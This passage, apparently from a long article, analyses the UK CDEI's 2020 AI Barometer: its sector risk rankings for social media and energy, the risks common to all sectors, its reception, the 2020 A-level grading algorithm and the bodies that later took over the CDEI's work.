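| 5 | Misinformation and disinformation | Undermining democratic debate | Regulator resourcing |

Eight risks fell into the quadrant for higher likelihood and higher impact, including addictive design, which was not in any of the top-five lists. The CDEI admitted that harms in this sector were hard to judge because many were new. Researchers had little access to the platforms' data, and experts disagreed about how much damage a dominant company does when its services are free.

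The opportunities and risks involved much the same data and techniques. The CDEI listed targeted advertising among the easier gains, although the panel feared that similar targeting could manipulate people. Social media data could also help researchers learn how young people talk about mental health. Automatically moderating content, detecting false content and identifying vulnerable users could bring larger benefits but were harder to achieve because they could interfere with free speech and personal autonomy.

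### Political adverts

Political micro-targeting means using personal data to show different adverts to small groups of voters. The statement that panellists judged concerned only a lack of transparency in this targeting, such as hidden funding or misleading claims. A separate statement covered the manipulation of people's behaviour and beliefs. The top ranking therefore does not mean that the panel thought targeted adverts were especially good at changing votes.

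In December 2019 Ipsos MORI polled about 2,200 UK adults online for the CDEI, and 40 per cent expected targeted political adverts to have a negative effect on general elections. Many others expected no effect. People were slightly more positive than negative about targeted adverts for products. The poll cannot show whether targeted adverts work, but the CDEI argued that suspicion alone could do harm if it made people trust elections less.

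The CDEI had already recommended public archives of political adverts and clear notices telling users when an advert was targeted at them. The Elections Act 2022 has since required online political adverts to name the people behind them. This addresses the panel's concern about hidden sponsors but does not show voters why they are seeing a particular advert. Who Targets Me, a campaign group named in the Barometer's acknowledgements, was still asking for near-real-time disclosure of campaigns' targeting and spending in *Better regulation for digital political advertising in the UK* (2026). The group also concluded from more than a decade of research that the benefits of digital political advertising generally outweigh the drawbacks, a milder view than the panel's ranking implies.

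Who Targets Me is now more worried about the volume of digital adverts. In *How digital advertising broke the economics of election campaigning* (2026), it estimated that campaigns spent about £215,000 on them in the Holborn and St Pancras by-election. At £8 per thousand views, that would buy about 27 million views, or 382 for each of the 70,302 eligible voters. The true number per voter must be lower, since some adverts reached commuters and people outside the constituency. The estimate is also uncertain because the platforms' public records give only rough figures for spending.

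The CDEI had observed that rules written for television did not carry over easily to the internet. Parliament is considering further changes to election law, and *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*, on the UK Parliament website, would extend the ban on political advertising on television and radio to services such as YouTube. The House of Lords had not yet considered the amendment in late November 2026. Peers were then preparing to examine the bill's rules on political finance, according to Kambo (2026) in *Loose ends*.

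### The market power of platforms

A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which attracts still more people. The company also gets more data, so it can target adverts better and enter new markets with an advantage. Users find it hard to leave because their photos, messages and friends are in one place. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2019 that most people kept the default privacy settings, which gave platforms more data than users expected or wanted.

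Businesses also depended on these companies. YouTube had at least 40,000 full-time creators, whose income could fall if the site changed how it recommended videos. Shops on Amazon and news publishers that relied on search engines were in a similar position, with few comparable alternatives.

Panellists suggested more transparency, competition rules designed for digital services, and standards that would let people move their data elsewhere. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 largely followed the second suggestion. It lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, and then set rules for how the company treats customers and competitors. The first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google, but not social media.

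### Addictive design and the ban for under-16s

The CDEI used "addictive design" to mean features such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos and frequent notifications. Some platforms also used what psychologists call variable rewards, which work in a similar way to gambling. An algorithm learns what a user enjoys and spaces it out unpredictably among less interesting posts, so the user keeps scrolling in case the next one is better. When somebody stopped using a platform, it might show that person's posts to more people, then notify the user of the new likes to tempt them back.

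In 2020 the main protections against overuse were voluntary, such as time limits users could set for themselves. A 2019 US Senate bill would have banned autoplay and endless scrolling and limited people to 30 minutes a day on each platform, but it failed, partly for lack of evidence that it would work. The CDEI noted that heavy users were more exposed to harms such as bullying, but that researchers disagreed about cause and effect. It wanted better evidence before regulators acted.

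The Online Safety Act 2023 made Ofcom the regulator for online safety and required platforms to reduce the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography or certain other harmful material have had to check users' ages. The Act did much less about two of the panel's top risks. It places no general duty on platforms to remove legal misinformation that adults see, and it leaves political micro-targeting to election law.

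The government went further for children in June 2026, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) announced a ban after a national consultation. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), nine in ten parents backed a ban for under-16s, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be able to use at least some platforms. These figures show strong support among respondents, but they don't measure the harm platforms do.

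The ban will start on 26 May 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), published on 7 December. It will apply to platforms that show users other people's posts and have either an endless feed or persuasive features, such as visible likes or recommendation algorithms, together with prominent ways to interact. The government also plans to turn off autoplay and set overnight curfews by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, who will be able to change these settings. The CDEI had thought addictive design too vague to regulate easily. Ministers have therefore listed specific features, so Ofcom will not have to prove that a particular app is addictive. The panel's concern has thus led to some of the strictest rules in the sector, although the panel did not rank addictive design among its top five risks.

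### What the energy panel ranked

Energy and utilities had the shortest list, with 21 risks, and 21 panellists answered the survey.

| Rank | Most likely | Highest impact | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulator resourcing | Higher-impact cyberattacks | Regulator resourcing |
| 2 | Lack of transparency in data use | Loss of public benefits due to underuse | Higher-impact cyberattacks |
| 3 | Digital exclusion | Regulator resourcing | Loss of public benefits due to underuse |
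| 4 | Unequal access to smart meter data | Lower trust in AI | Digital exclusion |
| 5 | Loss of public benefits due to underuse | Lack of explainability | Lower trust in institutions |

Lower trust in institutions made the combined list without being in the top five for either likelihood or impact, because multiplying the two ratings favours risks that score fairly high on both.

Energy regulators had to prepare for more AI while also dealing with cyberattacks, new suppliers and the move to cleaner energy. They struggled to match private salaries for data specialists, and panellists reported that regulators did not feel they had a mandate to support disruptive innovation. The finance panel, by contrast, complained mainly about regulators' ability to supervise firms. An overly cautious energy regulator could also delay cuts in emissions.

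Digital exclusion is the risk that new products mostly help people who are already well off or good with technology. A "time of use" tariff, for example, charges less for electricity when demand is low. Somebody with an electric car can save money by charging it overnight, but a tenant who cannot install new equipment may gain little. Many people on low incomes already used prepayment meters, which could cost more.

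The CDEI considered efficient energy use and more consumer choice the easier opportunities to achieve. Running a cleaner grid, predicting when equipment will fail and giving vulnerable customers better support were harder, mostly because they required organisations to combine their data.

### Why unused energy data was a risk

Underuse ranked so high because the UK had committed to net zero emissions, and panellists thought data could help it get there. A grid with many solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars is harder to balance than one with a few large power stations. Operators can plan better if they know where and when people use electricity. Researchers could also combine energy and buildings data to find households in fuel poverty (unable to afford to heat their homes properly).

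Firms feared losing a commercial advantage if they shared data, public bodies were cautious, and following the rules on access to smart meter data was expensive. An official programme to modernise energy data had already proposed that data be "presumed open". But the panel could not recommend releasing everything, because meter readings reveal a lot about the people in a home.

Smart meters can record electricity use every half hour, and the CDEI warned that this data could reveal religious beliefs. A rise in the morning suggests when people get up, and a long flat period may mean that nobody is in. Over several weeks, the pattern can show working hours and mealtimes. If a household regularly starts cooking before dawn for one month a year, somebody might guess that the family observes Ramadan. The CDEI also warned that one person's consent to share the data covers everybody else in the home.

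Privacy risks nevertheless ranked lower in energy than in most other sectors. Energy firms held comparatively little personal data, and smart meter data had its own access rules. Detail makes meter readings both useful and sensitive, so the panel's hopes for more sharing depended on people trusting those rules. Publishing street averages would protect individuals better but would not identify a cold house that needs help.

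### AI's own use of electricity

The energy list included the risk that data centres for AI would substantially increase electricity demand and perhaps carbon emissions. The CDEI put this risk in the quadrant for lower likelihood and lower impact. The chapter gave more attention to AI as a way of saving energy, and reported that Google had used it to cut the energy needed to cool its data centres by 40 per cent. The saving in a data centre's total electricity use would be smaller. If cooling took a quarter of the electricity, for instance, the total saving would be 10 per cent, and a company could soon use that up by adding more computers.

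Large AI data centres have since become a major new source of electricity demand, so in hindsight this was one of the ranking's weakest judgements. But the panel was looking only three years ahead, to about early 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and most of the expansion came after the three-year period. Panellists also scored each risk only relative to the others on the list. The ranking was a poor guide for anyone planning power stations or grid connections, because these take much longer than three years to build.

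## What the sectors had in common, and how the report was received

The energy panel worried about unused data and the criminal justice panel about police cameras, but both listed some of the same risks in nearly the same words. The CDEI used these common risks to look for problems that government could tackle in several sectors at once. It also compared what made opportunities hard to achieve, and concluded that public distrust was the most fundamental barrier to innovation.

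### The common risks

The CDEI published a table of 19 common risks, coloured to show whether each was higher, medium or lower in each sector. It named five as the top risks: biased algorithms, poor explainability, regulators' lack of resources, failure to get people's meaningful consent to use their data, and loss of trust in institutions. Cyberattacks were fourth in the table, above consent and trust, but the CDEI left them out of the five without explaining why.

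ITPro's *Businesses put AI innovation on hold to avoid public backlash* reported that the colours showed bias and poor explainability as severe in four of the five sectors. The lists of risks that the panels judged give less support than that summary suggests. A ranking only compares a risk with others on the same list, but the lists do show which risks each panel was asked to judge.

| Common risk | Criminal justice | Finance | Health | Social media | Energy |
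|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | 3rd combined | 1st combined | 2nd combined | No direct statement | No direct statement |
| Poor explainability | 2nd combined | 3rd combined | Higher likelihood, lower impact | No statement | 5th for impact |
| Regulator resourcing | No statement | 1st for impact | Lower likelihood, higher impact | 2nd for likelihood | 1st combined |
| Failed consent | 2nd for likelihood (police facial recognition) | Outside the top fives | Higher likelihood, higher impact | No direct statement | Outside the top fives |
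| Loss of trust in institutions | 5th for impact | Outside the top fives | 2nd for impact | Lower likelihood, higher impact | 5th combined |

Only three panels judged a statement about biased algorithmic decisions. The closest statement on the social media list was about discriminatory targeting, such as showing job adverts only to men, and the CDEI put it in the box for lower likelihood and lower impact. The energy list included poor or biased data, but the harm described was badly designed energy schemes, not discrimination. A fourth severe rating for bias must therefore come from a loosely related statement or from the CDEI's own judgement. Bias is still the best-supported common finding, because it made the combined top three in every sector that judged it directly.

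The evidence that the sectors shared a concern about regulator resourcing is more mixed. The CDEI wrote that this risk scored similarly in health and other sectors, but also placed it among the few less likely risks in health. The energy panel ranked it the most likely risk. Participants in the health workshop talked less about regulators' budgets than about which regulator was responsible for what.

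The table also left out the risk that society would lose benefits because people underuse AI and data, which all five panels had judged. It covered only one cause of underuse, low digital maturity. The CDEI observed that views on underuse varied by sector. If that was why it omitted the risk, the choice was odd, since the table was meant to show how risks varied.

The CDEI's rankings also give little support to one of its examples of variation between sectors. It wrote that the undervaluing of public data, where public bodies share data with companies without knowing what it is worth, was a far greater hazard in healthcare than in any other sector. But only the health and criminal justice lists included this risk, and the CDEI put it in the same box in both, with higher likelihood and lower impact.

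The CDEI suggested five factors that might make a common risk worse in one sector than another: how advanced the use of AI was, how much personal data it involved, how directly decisions affected people, how public and private bodies worked together, and what rules already existed. All are plausible, but a comparison of only five sectors cannot show which matters most.

### Easier and harder opportunities

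The CDEI found a clearer pattern in the opportunities. The easier ones saved office time, freed professionals for work that needs judgement, or gave customers better apps and new products. The harder ones included improving a whole system, assessing risk more fairly, supporting vulnerable people while respecting their autonomy, and tackling misinformation while respecting free speech.

Roger Taylor said the second group was harder because these projects needed several organisations to work together, used large amounts of complex data about people, and affected decisions with immediate consequences for people's lives. A bank can introduce a chatbot on its own, for example, but tracing a money-laundering network may require records from several banks.

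Predictive maintenance does not fit this explanation. It uses sensor data to identify when equipment such as a wind turbine needs repair, and it requires little or no personal data. The CDEI described it as commonplace in the energy sector but also listed it among the harder opportunities.

### Barriers and governance

The CDEI grouped the barriers into six types and suggested remedies for each.

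| Barrier | Main problems | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor or unrepresentative data, old systems, reluctance to share | National datasets, secure infrastructure, trusted ways to share data |
| Knowledge | Little evidence of effects, public disagreement about acceptable uses | Researchers' access to platform data, citizen councils, ethics committees |
| Workforce | Too few data specialists, lack of diversity | Training, changes to recruitment |
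| Market | Projects that take years to pay off, remedies that reduce profits | National datasets, public disclosure, independent audit |
| Governance | Inconsistent rules, secrecy about how organisations use AI | Coordinated policy, aligned standards, disclosure and audit |
| Trust | Doubts that AI is safe or serves its users' interests | Public education, action on the workforce and data governance barriers |

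The CDEI gave governance the most attention because government can change it directly. One major problem was that nobody could say who was responsible for a system. Healthcare has several regulators, but none had central responsibility for bias in diagnostic software. The Equality Act and the Human Rights Act usually applied only once a product was on the market or close to it. Giving each regulator more money would not settle which of them should check the software before then.

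In policing, by contrast, more than 40 forces were free to set their own rules. The panel's example of good practice was West Midlands Police, which had an ethics committee of academics and community members. The committee published its minutes, and the force promised not to start a data project without the committee's approval. This let local people see and question what the force was doing, although the CDEI doubted whether every force could sustain such a committee.

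Unclear data protection rules also made organisations cautious. Some hospital trusts were reluctant to share data, and the CDEI thought developers might have turned to health data from other countries as a result. British hospitals would then more often use software trained on foreign patients, as in the West Midlands radiology trial.

Several panels praised the Information Commissioner's "sandbox", in which organisations develop new services with the regulator's help. Some panellists wanted regulators to have more access to companies' data. The CDEI pointed out that many regulators already had the power to demand it, so a lack of staff who could analyse it may have been the greater obstacle.

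### The argument about public distrust

In the CDEI's view, poor data, uncoordinated policy and a lack of transparency fed public distrust, which then held back both customers and companies. For example, households that do not trust their energy supplier might refuse to share detailed meter readings, so the supplier cannot develop a service that would cut their bills. The households then see no benefit from sharing data, so they keep refusing. Other suppliers may decide that asking for the data isn't worth the bad publicity.

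This could well happen, but the Barometer contains little direct evidence of how often it did. The CDEI listed insufficient information about public attitudes as a barrier. Its public poll covered targeted adverts, not whether people avoided AI services because they distrusted them. The panels' views do not clearly support the conclusion either. Loss of trust in AI ranked fifteenth among the 19 common risks, though loss of trust in institutions ranked sixth.

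The argument also works better for some technologies than others. People can turn down a health app or refuse to share their meter readings, but they cannot easily opt out of police cameras, credit scores or social networks. In these last cases, an organisation can keep expanding its use of AI without winning people's trust, and distrust is more likely to lead to protests or court cases than to low take-up.

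Distrust can also be justified. A public information campaign should not reassure people who know of allegations that police forces have kept custody photographs unlawfully. The CDEI suggested both public education and better governance, which would address the reason for the distrust.

### Launch and reception

The CDEI presented the Barometer at an online event on the morning of 18 June 2020. Future Care Capital's *CDEI AI Barometer virtual launch event* (2020) lists three outside speakers: Areeq Chowdhury of WebRoots Democracy, Cathryn Ross of the Regulatory Horizons Council, and Annemarie Naylor of Future Care Capital.

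Much of the debate about facial recognition concerned its accuracy for Black and Asian people. Computer Weekly's *AI bias and privacy issues require more than clever tech* reported Chowdhury's argument that the problem was wider than the technology, because systemic discrimination builds up from many policies over time. Even a perfectly accurate camera could add to unfair policing if officers mainly used it in neighbourhoods they already over-policed. Separate statements about inaccurate or biased tools do not fully capture this problem, although the risk the panel ranked highest for impact, the entrenchment of over-policing, comes close.

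Ross called public trust and legitimacy "a biting constraint" on the adoption of technology and argued that regulation could help build trust. She also observed that data rules were often specific to one sector while AI was used across many, and called for coordinated regulation. She thought the pandemic had shown that people would accept more risk for a large enough benefit, such as saving lives. This suggests that low adoption may sometimes reflect a weak benefit rather than a lack of trust. Naylor stressed transparency.

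The technology trade association techUK praised the report as detailed and timely, but techUK had contributed to the work. Most summaries for lawyers were neutral, including SCL's *Public distrust is the most fundamental brake on AI* (2020) and Hervey's *The UK Takes The Temperature Of AI Opportunities, Risks And Governance* (2020). ITPro's headline went further than the evidence. The CDEI had warned that companies might avoid innovation for fear of a backlash, but it had not measured how many had put projects on hold.

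Substantial criticism of the report is scarce, and none of these responses examined how the CDEI produced the rankings. The House of Lords asked the sharpest questions in September, after a failure in a sector the Barometer had left out.

### The exam-grading algorithm

The government cancelled summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to award A-level grades. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, the algorithm used the ranking but not the predictions. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for its current pupils' previous exam results. It then assigned the grades in rank order.

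An excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could miss a top grade because nobody there had recently earned one. Pupils in very small groups kept their teachers' predictions, which were usually more generous, and this tended to help private schools. The algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of the predicted grades. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government abandoned the algorithm and let pupils have the predicted grade if it was higher.

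Roger Taylor chaired both Ofqual and the CDEI at the time. Two months earlier, in his foreword to the Barometer, he had mentioned education as a field where automated decision support might reduce bias. But the CDEI had not convened an education panel, so exam grading was missing from the lists because of the choice of sectors, not because the experts made a mistake.

The episode is a fairer test of the common risks. Two of the top five, biased decisions and loss of trust in institutions, describe much of what went wrong. The CDEI's account of governance fits less well, because it mostly treated regulators as overseers who needed more staff and clearer powers, and here the regulator had designed the system itself.

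The panels may also have underrated the loss of trust in AI, the risk that a controversial use in one sector could make people more worried about AI elsewhere. One peer believed this had happened, telling the Lords on 9 September that the "A-level algorithm fiasco" had hugely damaged trust in the government's use of AI (Parallel Parliament, 2020). This was a politician's judgement, not a measurement, but it shows how quickly an error in schools became an argument about AI across government.

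The same peer wanted an Act of Parliament to establish the CDEI and define its role. Another peer linked the barriers in the Barometer to the exam results, delays to the contact-tracing app and a scrapped Home Office visa algorithm. The minister agreed that trust was important and pointed to the new National Data Strategy, but made no commitment on the CDEI's status.

### The bias review and the second edition

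The CDEI's review of algorithmic bias, published in November 2020, covered policing, financial services, recruitment and local government. It recommended that public bodies be required to disclose when an algorithm significantly influences important decisions about individuals. The Barometer had raised the lack of transparency as a general concern, and the review proposed a specific duty that government could impose to address it. A year later, the government published a standard for recording such uses.

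The CDEI had planned to expand the Barometer within twelve months. The second edition came out in December 2021, about six months late, and added recruitment, transport and education, which had been the most obvious omission from the first. It drew on more than 80 experts and a survey of almost 1,000 businesses. The survey filled a gap in the first edition, which had relied on small expert panels to explain what held companies back.

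There does not appear to have been a third edition.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the end of the three-year period the first panels considered. The 2020 lists already contained several of the harms people now associate with such systems. The social media panel ranked false content produced at scale third on its combined list. The criminal justice list included chatbots that give wrong legal advice, though not among its ten most urgent risks. The finance list included customers not realising that their adviser was a chatbot.

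None of the lists included a single system that could write legal advice, computer code, school essays and propaganda. Each chatbot in the Barometer did only one job. Dividing AI by sector tends to miss general-purpose systems, because each panel sees only its own part of the risk. If hospitals, banks and courts all use the same model, a fault in it affects all three at once. The finance panel had noticed a similar danger in banks' dependence on a few cloud providers, but nobody applied the idea to AI models.

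It would be harsh to blame the panellists for this, because they had finished their surveys before OpenAI described GPT-3, an earlier language model, in May 2020. The CDEI also aimed to rank near-term risks, and in health it explicitly looked only at technology that organisations were already using at scale.

The CDEI clearly left out some other risks to limit the report's scope. Its general classification of risks gave unsafe self-driving cars and job losses from automation as examples, but neither appeared on any of the five sector lists.

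### What replaced the CDEI

The government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. Its remit stayed the same, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology split the unit's role among several teams, including the Government Digital Service and the AI Opportunities Unit. If Parliament had put the CDEI on a statutory footing, as the peer suggested in 2020, ministers could not have broken it up so easily.

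Different bodies now do parts of its work. The AI Security Institute, a government body, studies the risks of the most advanced models. In a May 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, a minister said the institute had worked with all the leading AI companies before they released models, including with Anthropic on Mythos. This approach suits the general-purpose systems that the Barometer's sector lists missed, but it is less suited to finding an unfair police watch list or a badly designed grading formula, because neither needs an advanced model.

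The Government Digital Service has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met in March 2026. Its chair describes its purpose in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026). Like the Barometer's panels, it draws on the public sector, industry, academia and civil society, but its job is to advise and challenge the government and help shape standards. Neither body appears to have taken over the CDEI's task of asking experts in each sector to rank that sector's risks.
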